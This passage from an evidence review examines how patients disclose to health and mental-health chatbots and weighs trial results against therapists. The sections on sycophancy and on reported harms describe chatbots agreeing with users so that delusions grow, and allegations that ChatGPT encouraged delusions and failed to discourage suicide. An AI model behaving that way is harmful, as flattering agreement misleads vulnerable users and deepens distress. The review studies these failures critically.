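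Users nevertheless rated the app above 4.9 out of 5 for acceptability and above 92 out of 100 for usability. Usability ratings were somewhat lower among the 14 LGBTQ participants (88) than among straight participants (95). With such a small group, it is hard to know whether the difference reflects a real problem, but it deserves attention because stigma may affect these users most.

Govathson and colleagues write that participants confided in the chatbot more than they would have in a typical counselling session. The transcripts show that participants confided a great deal, but the study included no counselling sessions for comparison, so the claim that they confided more is untested. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how the chatbot compares with human counsellors.

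### Body image and women's health

In a study of body image, participants themselves compared a chatbot with a human listener. In *Exploring Body Image Awareness With a Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agent*, Zhang, Zayed and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 adults aged 20 to 30 before and after they used a chatbot called TrueBalance at home for a week. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o through the messaging app Telegram, and participants used anonymous IDs. None had ever been diagnosed with an eating disorder.

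One woman said she would be "more conservative" with a human and wouldn't ask some questions at all, especially of someone she didn't know. Another wrote to the chatbot about snacking at midnight, when her friends were asleep. The chatbot's availability at that hour may have mattered to her as much as its inability to judge her.

The conversations seem more intimate in the interviews than in the message counts. Zhang and colleagues classed 75 of the 933 messages as self-disclosure, and these came from nine of the 15 participants. The largest category was diet plans, with 175 messages. A request for a diet plan can be a cautious way to raise a worry about one's body, but it isn't always. The study had no human listener for comparison, so the counts can't show whether the woman who expected to be more guarded with a person would have been more guarded.

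Zaman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot for Women's Health (HerCare)*, tested a chatbot that answers questions about subjects such as contraception, fertility and endometriosis. For each question, HerCare retrieves passages from Mayo Clinic web pages and from women's discussions on Reddit. It estimates the user's emotions from the question's wording and chooses a suitable tone. GPT-4 then writes the reply, with labels showing which parts are medical guidance and which come from other women. If a user sounds distressed, HerCare is supposed to acknowledge the distress before suggesting what to do.

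The 243 women who completed a session between December 2024 and January 2025 gave the chatbot median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 on every aspect. However, participants had to be comfortable discussing intimate health topics and willing to let the researchers record their chats, which excluded the women most likely to hold back. Another 92 eligible women agreed to take part but did not finish, and their ratings might have been lower. The study did not compare the chatbot with a clinician or another chatbot.

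The researchers also used software to score the emotional tone of each message. Users' questions ranged from slightly negative to neutral, while HerCare's replies were strongly positive, showing that the replies used encouraging words. A woman who had just described severe pain might find such words comforting or might feel that the chatbot had not taken her seriously.

### Why the interviews and the experiment disagree

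One reason for the conflict is that Alsaad and colleagues asked people to predict their behaviour, while participants in the other studies had real conversations. People who have never used a medical chatbot have to guess how it would feel, and may base that guess on their general opinion of AI. Experience can change that opinion, as it may have for the patients in the Boston trial.

Whether people chose to use the chatbot also matters. Alsaad and colleagues assigned people to a chatbot at random, whereas the women who tried HerCare had responded to an invitation to use one. People who dislike confiding in machines would mostly have ignored that invitation, but a clinic that replaced its intake interview with a chatbot would have to serve them too.

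Anonymity may be the most important difference. The participants in Johannesburg had false names and the TrueBalance users had anonymous IDs, while a patient in a consultation usually has a name and a medical record. In *Digital Confessions*, perceived anonymity was the factor that directly affected disclosure, so some of the comfort that users attribute to talking to a machine may come from being unidentifiable. An anonymous chat with a human nurse might provide much of the same comfort.

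How much people disclose also depends on what the chatbot asks. In the walk-in clinic near Toronto, every patient believed they were typing to a chatbot, but hidden clinicians got satisfactory answers about tobacco, alcohol and drugs more often than GPT-4 did. Believing that nobody is judging them can make patients willing to answer, but they still need to be asked follow-up questions.

### Privacy as a limit on comfort

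Your Choice was private during the study, but its purpose was to pass information to a health worker. A sample summary describes a man who doesn't know his partner's HIV status, uses condoms inconsistently and worries about his low sex drive. It also includes a comment that relying on alcohol is not a healthy solution. These details were recorded under a false name in the study, but in a clinic the health worker would read them just before meeting the man.

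Some users evidently had doubts about confidentiality. One told the chatbot that a self-test had been negative, then added, "please don't share my status". This user was willing to tell the chatbot the result but didn't want it to reach whoever might be behind it. Many of the Boston patients had similar doubts.

Protecting privacy can make a chatbot less useful. Because Your Choice did not collect users' locations, it couldn't tell them where to get PrEP nearby. Anonymity would also make it difficult to contact a user who had described an emergency and then stopped replying.

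Participants in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a project to design a health chatbot with people from ethnic minorities, said they would feel encouraged to answer truthfully if they had clear information about who had made the chatbot, how it would store and use their data, and who could see that data. Alsaad and colleagues similarly recommend that a chatbot explain its data security before asking sensitive questions.

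This advice assumes that the truth is reassuring. If the answers will go into a permanent record, an honest explanation may make patients say less, as the soldiers did on their official forms. That would be a reasonable decision for a patient who understood the risk. To encourage more disclosure, the service would then have to change what happens to the data, because a friendlier introduction would not remove the reason for caution.

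### Abortion, genetic risk, cancer and the end of life

Studies that compare what patients tell a chatbot and a clinician about abortion, genetic risk, cancer or dying are hard to find. Gratch and colleagues cite a 1990 study of underreporting in face-to-face interviews as evidence that people are more willing to report an abortion on a questionnaire they fill in themselves. A chatbot might have the same advantage, though someone who fears legal consequences may worry more about a stored transcript than about an interviewer's opinion.

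Gratch and colleagues also suggested, but did not test, that cancer patients might be more honest with a virtual interviewer. A patient may hide side effects for fear that her oncologist will reduce her radiation dose and let the cancer progress. But if the interviewer passes the information to the oncologist, she has the same reason to hide it.

Findings about HIV or body image may not carry over to conversations about genetic risk or the end of life. Someone deciding whether to stop treatment may feel little shame but a great need for company, and would then get more from a caring person than from a chatbot that can't judge them.

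### What raises trust, and when it is warranted

A patient's trust in a chatbot is warranted if the chatbot is as accurate and private as the patient believes. Designers can increase trust without improving the chatbot's accuracy or privacy. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026) showed people still images of a medical chatbot. The chatbot was pictured as a photograph of a woman, a cartoon woman or an abstract icon, and its replies were written with or without empathic wording.

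Both the more human appearance and the empathic wording increased trust and willingness to use the chatbot, and each strengthened the other's effect. Eye tracking showed no such interaction in where people looked, so the combination did not seem to work by drawing more attention to the screen. The experiment measured first impressions of a static page, and trust might change after a bad answer. But the extra trust produced by the photograph was not a response to better advice, because a photograph contains no information about whether the advice is right.

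Other results suggest that trust is only loosely related to accuracy. The participants in Johannesburg gave their app nearly perfect ratings although some of its answers were wrong. Landrum and colleagues' participants doubted accurate advice when it surprised them, and the untrained users in the Oxford trial could hardly tell good suggestions from bad. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar symptom usually has no independent way to check the answer, so these results don't mean that patients are careless.

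In a follow-up survey of 281 people who used both LLMs and search engines for health questions, Mendel and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the two, although participants considered LLMs less useful. They suggest that people trust a source when they think it is competent and believe it protects their interests. Participants thought search engines served advertisers more than LLMs did, which may have offset the advantage of seeming more useful, but the survey did not test this explanation directly.

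People may use a system that they don't fully trust. Ouyang and colleagues cite a Chinese survey in which 62% of respondents were willing to try diagnosis and treatment involving AI, but only 44% trusted its diagnoses. They also cite an American survey in which 66% had little confidence that their healthcare system would use AI responsibly. High usage therefore doesn't show that people feel safe telling a chatbot everything.

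Some designers try to build closeness by having the chatbot disclose feelings of its own. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes one such chatbot that encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time, and other research in which even deep disclosures by a chatbot failed to create intimacy. When the technique works, users trust the chatbot partly because of experiences it never had.

HerCare's labels are a better approach in principle, because they give users a reason to trust some statements more than others. A woman can see that a claim about contraception comes from the Mayo Clinic and that a story about side effects comes from Reddit. But Zaman and colleagues did not compare HerCare with a version without labels, and no clinicians checked the answers independently. A user who relied on the Mayo Clinic label would still have to trust that GPT-4 had reported the source correctly.

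## Conversations about distress: therapy trials, simulations and reported harms

In psychotherapy, the conversation is itself the treatment, not just a means to a diagnosis, so a chatbot that responds badly is treating badly. The working alliance is the bond between therapist and client together with their agreement on goals and tasks, and is usually measured by questionnaire. Since 2025, randomised trials have tested whether conversations with LLM chatbots relieve distress and, in some cases, whether users form a working alliance with the chatbot.

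### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States began developing Therabot, a text chatbot, in 2019. It runs on an LLM with extra training on dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (*NEJM AI*, March 2025), reports a trial of Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder.

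The researchers recruited participants through advertisements on Meta's platforms, gave 106 of them Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted its users every day. For another four they could keep using it without prompts. Depression scores on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, fell in both groups, according to the appraisal National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*:

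| Average fall in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

The most quoted result, a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, compares Therabot's users with their own starting point. By eight weeks, people on the waiting list had improved by more than half as much without the chatbot, so only the difference between the groups can be attributed to Therabot. That difference was still considerable at eight weeks, at 0.79 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.63 for concerns about weight.

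Nearly all participants with access used the app, and they sent 260 messages on average over about six hours. Their alliance score averaged 3.59, which Heinz and colleagues describe as similar to scores in ordinary outpatient therapy. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), people often started conversations themselves and used the app more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend".

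Staff read Therabot's replies only after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. They made about one correction for every 2,000 of the roughly 26,000 messages users sent, and about one for every eight people with access. A service without staff would not have corrected those replies. Michael Heinz, the first author, told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, and Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the warning for users in a crisis.

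### Why a waiting list cannot show equality with a therapist

Jacobson also called the results comparable to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. The trial had no therapists, so this claim rests on results from other studies. Let *B* be the average improvement with the chatbot and *W* the improvement on its waiting list. Let *T′* and *W′* be the same figures for therapy and a waiting list in some earlier trial. Comparing the two published effects gives:

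(*B* − *W*) − (*T′* − *W′*) = (*B* − *T′*) − (*W* − *W′*)

The last term is zero only if the two waiting lists improved equally, and they may not have. In a 2026 trial of another chatbot, Kai, the waiting list's depression scores on the same questionnaire rose by 0.99 points over 12 weeks, while scores on Therabot's waiting list fell by 2.63 points in four weeks. That gap of 3.6 points is as large as Therabot's effect. Therabot's participants had more severe symptoms at the start, and people who join a study during a bad spell often improve anyway. Even if the waiting lists had improved equally, the earlier therapists would have treated different patients.

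Comparing the chatbot with a waiting list also cannot separate the effect of the conversation from the effects of everything that came with it. Participants knew whether they had received the chatbot, and those who had were getting daily prompts and may have expected to feel better. The National Elf Service points out that about 27% of participants were receiving other treatment. People who answer an advertisement for an AI therapist are also probably more open to one than most patients.

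To test whether a chatbot is as good as a therapist, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to one or the other. They would also have to decide beforehand how much worse the chatbot could do and still count as equal, and recruit enough people for the whole confidence interval to fall within that margin. Such comparisons are still uncommon. The comparators in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a 2026 review of 23 sets of studies with students, include waiting lists, information leaflets and similar material, simple digital tools and other chatbots.

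### Chatbots against human-delivered treatment

The Kai trial did include a human treatment. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list in 2025. Kai combines exercises from several therapies with free conversation, and licensed clinicians review messages that its software flags as signs of acute distress. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, give fuller figures for what is apparently the same trial, with 977 students. Higher scores mean worse symptoms:

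| Average score | Before | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Anxiety, group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Anxiety, waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |
| Depression, Kai | 7.64 | 6.72 | 6.52 |
| Depression, group therapy | 8.15 | 7.88 | 8.04 |
| Depression, waiting list | 7.91 | 8.90 | 8.75 |

Kai's lead over group therapy on anxiety was about two points, but more than half of it came from the therapy group getting worse. For anxiety, group therapy did no better than waiting, so it was a weak benchmark. It did help with depression, where Kai's lead was only 0.65 points and not significant by the trial's own standard. Kai's users also gained more in well-being than either comparison group. Among students who began above the usual cutoff for anxiety, 56.5% of Kai's users ended below it, compared with 10.4% in group therapy.

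Shoshani and colleagues think availability explains much of the advantage. A student could write to Kai when anxiety struck, but had to wait up to a week for the next group session. A human therapist can hardly match this responsiveness, though it concerns when help arrives, not how well each reply fits. The trial provides little evidence about individual therapy, or about students with severe illness, whom it excluded. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* adds that students reported their own symptoms and that about 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up.

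In a Swedish experiment, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) gave 263 adults an online course with feedback from either an AI or a human. As in the earlier studies of written answers, participants were told, truthfully or not, which of the two had written it. They expected more from a human, but their anxiety fell almost as much with AI feedback, according to Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026). A psychologist reviewed the AI's feedback and the course supplied much of the treatment, so the result supports AI as a supervised assistant within a structured programme more than as a therapist in open conversation.

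Other researchers have scored the sessions themselves. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents from the British company Limbic outscored licensed therapists on a standard scale of CBT competence. The agents, which combine an LLM with Limbic's clinical reasoning software, also scored 43% higher than any LLM alone. According to Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists*, 227 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one typed session with an LLM, the same LLM with Limbic's software, or one of six therapists.

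Limbic's own staff ran the study, which included only six therapists. Typing may also have held the therapists back, as it did the physicians in Google's simulated consultations. One session can show competence, but not whether the client will return after a week when the exercises didn't work.

PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but struggle* reports a less favourable result from a study that compared a chatbot's session scores with those of human professionals in earlier research. The humans averaged 40.3 points and the chatbot 38.1, though the gap disappeared when the chatbot was compared with the six most rigorous human studies. The chatbot did better at conveying empathy and validating feelings, and worse at the therapy's specific techniques. Because the human scores came from other clients and settings, the pattern across skills is more informative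 than the totals.

### Whether the therapy, or merely talking, helps

A chatbot can do better than a waiting list even if its therapeutic method has no effect. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) gave 185 adults either a chatbot designed for solution-focused therapy, ordinary ChatGPT, or questionnaires only. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with the questionnaires, but neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. The therapy chatbot did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, and the two differed by only 0.19 points on the depression questionnaire.

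Perhaps most of the benefit comes from putting a problem into words and getting an attentive reply, whatever the method. However, the trial was too small to rule out a useful difference between the chatbots. It also gives no reason to think ChatGPT is as safe as a supervised therapy chatbot, because rare failures would seldom appear among so few people.

The Kai trial suggests that users' relationship with the chatbot may also contribute to improvement. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that users rated Kai's warmth, empathy and professionalism. Those who gave higher ratings used Kai more, and greater use was associated with greater improvement. The ratings cover the bond between user and chatbot but barely address agreement on goals and tasks, so Kai's "alliance" is a narrower measure than Therabot's.

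Students may also have kept writing because they were already feeling better. A trial that experimentally raised use of Limbic's CBT app gives some reason to doubt that more use brings more benefit. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, found that engagement with the app was 2.4 times as high as with digital workbooks and lasted 3.8 times as long, but the two were about equally effective after six weeks.

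Patients waiting for therapy may be harder to engage than volunteers. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, a British health service offered Wysa to people on its waiting list for talking therapy. Wysa is an established mental health chatbot that does not necessarily rely on an LLM. Of 625 people invited, 99 agreed and 76 entered the trial, but 30 of those later dropped out. Depression scores changed by almost the same amount with Wysa (2.62 points) as without it (2.59). Patients appreciated the easy access, but the limits of the conversation put some of them off.

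### Sympathy and questioning in a simulated psychiatric hospital

Trials measure whether people feel better, while simulations can show what the chatbot did in the conversation. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built the simulated patients in *MentalHospital* from 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records. Each patient is an LLM that reveals a memory only when the interviewer asks about the relevant topic. Eight psychiatrists and psychologists, 14 trainees and 12 LLMs interviewed the patients, ordered examinations, made diagnoses and planned treatment.

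Three of the scores concern the interview. Coverage is the share of the relevant facts in the patient's record that the interviewer brought out. Professionalism, from 1 to 5, reflects whether the questions pursued sensible clinical possibilities. Empathy, also from 1 to 5, reflects how far the interviewer's words acknowledged and eased distress. The table gives a selection of the results:

| Interviewer | Coverage | Professionalism | Expressed empathy |
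|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists and psychologists | 82% | 4.25 | 1.22 |
| Trainees | 78% | 3.86 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 3.63 | 1.50 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 51% | 2.85 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 3.48 | 2.09 |
| QwQ-32B | 30% | 3.72 | 2.13 |
| MedGemma-4B | 26% | 2.57 | 2.16 |

Every model with published scores beat the experts on expressed empathy but fell short of them on professionalism and coverage. The highest empathy score was only 2.16 out of 5, from a very small model that missed three quarters of the facts. GPT-5.5, the best interviewer among the models, expressed less empathy than the trainees.

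Scores for empathy and professionalism can diverge. In one case, a patient reports constant anxiety and sometimes hearing strange sounds. GPT-5.5 asks whether the sounds are like whispering in the ear or come from outside. Qwen3-14B calls the experience frightening, says it is sorry, assures the patient they are not alone and invites them to say more. GPT-5.5 scored 1 for empathy and 4 for professionalism, and Qwen3-14B scored the reverse. Over the whole interview, GPT-5.5 recovered 90% of the case and Qwen3-14B 7.5%.

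Both replies respond to what the patient said. The sympathetic one acknowledges the feeling the patient has already expressed, while the question about the sounds is meant to get missing information that could change the diagnosis. A good clinician can do both in two sentences, so the scores need not differ. They differ when an interviewer habitually does one and leaves out the other.

The experts' empathy score of 1.22 probably understates how empathetic they are with patients. Someone typing to a simulation has no real person to comfort, and psychiatrists often convey concern through tone and patience, which a score for expressed empathy cannot measure. The scores also came from AI evaluators that Yang and colleagues trained on ratings by other LLMs and on clinicians' preferences. These evaluators agreed closely with experts (0.944, where 1 is perfect), but the test included only answers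 that three experts had rated identically. Agreement would probably be lower on answers that experts rate differently, which are common when judging empathy.

The models were especially weak on mental status, meaning how the patient appears, speaks, thinks and feels during the interview. GPT-5.5 recovered 85% of the facts about the main complaint but 56% of those about mental status. A clinician learns much about mental status by noticing how someone answers.

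### A chatbot that reflected too much

Motivational interviewing has detailed rules for each turn, so it allows a closer look at technique. The interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change a habit, mainly by asking open questions and reflecting back what they say. A simple reflection repeats the content, and a complex one adds a meaning the person has only implied. The interviewer tries to draw out statements in favour of changing, which are called change talk.

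Shenoi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, tested a chatbot called Aimi, which runs on Llama 3.3. Before each reply, one step decides which stage the conversation has reached, another plans a response suited to that stage, and a third writes it. In early 2025, 18 adults in Singapore pretended to be physically inactive and had typed sessions with Aimi, a newly trained human coach and a scripted chatbot. An expert then coded every turn. The medians were:

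| | Aimi | Human coach | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change talk, as a share of relevant client statements | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Open questions, as a share of all questions | 90% | 61% | 50% |
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Expert's empathy rating, out of 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Delay before a reply | 4.8 seconds | 38 seconds | Almost none |

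Aimi drew out significantly more change talk than the human coach and asked significantly more open questions, but the expert rated both as average overall. The participants' own ratings of the three coaches did not differ significantly. The human coach had only brief training, and several people lost patience with the slow replies, so the comparison was not very demanding. Change talk is also easy to produce when the client is playing a part, and two thirds of the participants already met exercise guidelines.

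Participants complained mainly about Aimi's reflections, which score well under the coding scheme. One said that Aimi "repeated my sentences all the time to agree with me". Another asked for a suggestion, and Aimi turned the request back into a question. Reflection helps with grounding, the process of establishing that the listener has understood. Once both sides know this, another reflection adds nothing, and a person who asks for advice has said what they now want. Aimi could therefore follow the method correctly and still respond poorly to what the person had just said.

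The design also restricts what a client can discuss. If someone mentions stress at work during a session on exercise, Aimi acknowledges the remark and steers the session back to exercise. But the stress may be the reason the person doesn't exercise, or the subject they find hardest to bring up.

### Disagreement about what good support is

Chatbots for emotional support need a standard to aim at, but the people who give such support do not share one. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore chatted with a distressed client simulated by GPT-4o. Peer supporters are usually volunteers who draw on their own experience of mental health problems. As the participants typed, an LLM suggested replies and graphs showed the client's emotions. Six mental health professionals then reviewed recordings of the sessions.

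The peer supporters engaged seriously with the client, but the professionals repeatedly found that the supporters had missed signs of distress or given advice too early. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different aims. Peer supporters value equality and shared experience, while clinicians learn to assess risk and guide the conversation towards a goal. Clinicians might therefore see a remark like "I went through that too" as a distraction, even if peer supporters consider it the point of the conversation.

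Missing a sign of distress is harder to defend on either view. People also made the same mistake as many chatbots, offering a solution before finding out what was wrong. A chatbot's score may therefore depend on which group does the scoring.

### Agreeing where a therapist would slow down

Much of the concern about chatbots and distress involves excessive agreement, which AI researchers call sycophancy. In an invented example, a woman writes that her colleagues have stopped greeting her because they are planning to get her fired. A sycophantic chatbot might reply that this sounds like a cruel workplace and that she deserves better. A therapist might say that it must be painful to feel shut out, then ask when she first noticed it and whether anything else could explain it.

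Both replies are kind, but the therapist accepts only the feeling and leaves the explanation open, while the chatbot accepts the explanation too. In grounding terms, the chatbot's reply gives her evidence that they now agree about the plot, so her next message can build on it. She may add a closed door or an unanswered email as further signs of it, and each agreeable reply makes the earlier conclusion harder to question. Slowing down at the first step would have been easier than reversing after twenty turns.

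*The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a review of patients' use of LLMs, describes a similar process that Augustin and colleagues call an "amplification spiral". In this account, a chatbot that mirrors the user's language, adapts to them and agrees with them may help to elaborate a delusion, not just fail to correct it. The mechanism is plausible but unproven. In 2023, the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested that realistic conversations with chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis.

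Chatbots' tendency to agree with users is hard to remove because users like it. A reply that questions someone's interpretation is likely to feel less supportive, and users may rate it lower straight afterwards. High scores for warmth, including those that members of the public gave to written answers about mental health, are therefore not evidence that a chatbot would challenge a harmful belief. Making chatbots disagree more would not fully solve the problem, because a person who feels contradicted may stop talking. Therapists have to judge when their relationship with a patient can withstand a challenge.

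### What users say outside trials

Many people use general chatbots for support outside trials and without supervision. Kahlon and colleagues cite a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Among those users, 91.7% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, though the survey's researchers warned that flattery by the chatbots might explain part of this. About 63% had told nobody that they used a chatbot for such advice.

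In interviews with 19 users in 2024, most described their experiences as positive and felt that chatbots listened without judging them. This fits the comfort that people report when disclosing stigmatised problems. Some had turned to a chatbot because of cost and long waits, and one had found a psychologist's answers inadequate. Several nonetheless said that chatbots lacked real empathy and rarely took the initiative. A client who avoids a painful subject may depend on the therapist to raise it.

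Safety features sometimes disrupted these conversations. Companies say that their chatbots respond to worrying messages by referring the user to professional help or alerting staff. Some interviewees experienced the sudden change as rejection when they felt worst, and one began to censor what they wrote. A referral may be the right advice, but if it ends the exchange abruptly, the user may learn to hide what triggered it. Therabot's button for contacting a crisis service was supported by staff who could follow up, but general chatbots usually have no such staff.

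Surveys also link heavy use to poor mental health. In a survey of 20,847 American adults cited by Kahlon and colleagues, more frequent AI use was associated with a 30% greater risk of at least moderate depression. The survey cannot show which came first, and depressed people may turn to chatbots more. Similarly, the loneliest students in the Kai trial spent about twice as long with Kai each week as the least lonely. They also gained more from it, though Shoshani and colleagues caution that relying on AI could discourage some people from seeking human company.

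### Reported harms and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Evidence of serious harm consists mainly of individual cases. Kahlon and colleagues describe a 2026 review that collected 26 apparent cases of psychosis and two of depression and suicide in people who had used chatbots heavily. These cases deserve investigation, but they come from clinicians' reports and the press, which are more likely to record dramatic outcomes. They cannot show how often harm occurs or whether the chatbot caused it. Researchers also do not know whether a chatbot can bring on psychosis in someone with no existing vulnerability.

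A wider review of 119 papers, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, listed 22 types of mental health harm from LLM chatbots. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), the reviewers concluded that nobody yet knows how often sycophancy occurs or how it affects users.

Some of the reported harms are now before the courts. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits also allege harm.

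These are allegations. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Court cases could make long transcripts public, which would let clinicians see when a conversation went wrong and whether ChatGPT had questioned the user before then. But these transcripts would cover only conversations that ended badly, with no matching record of those in which a similar user got help.
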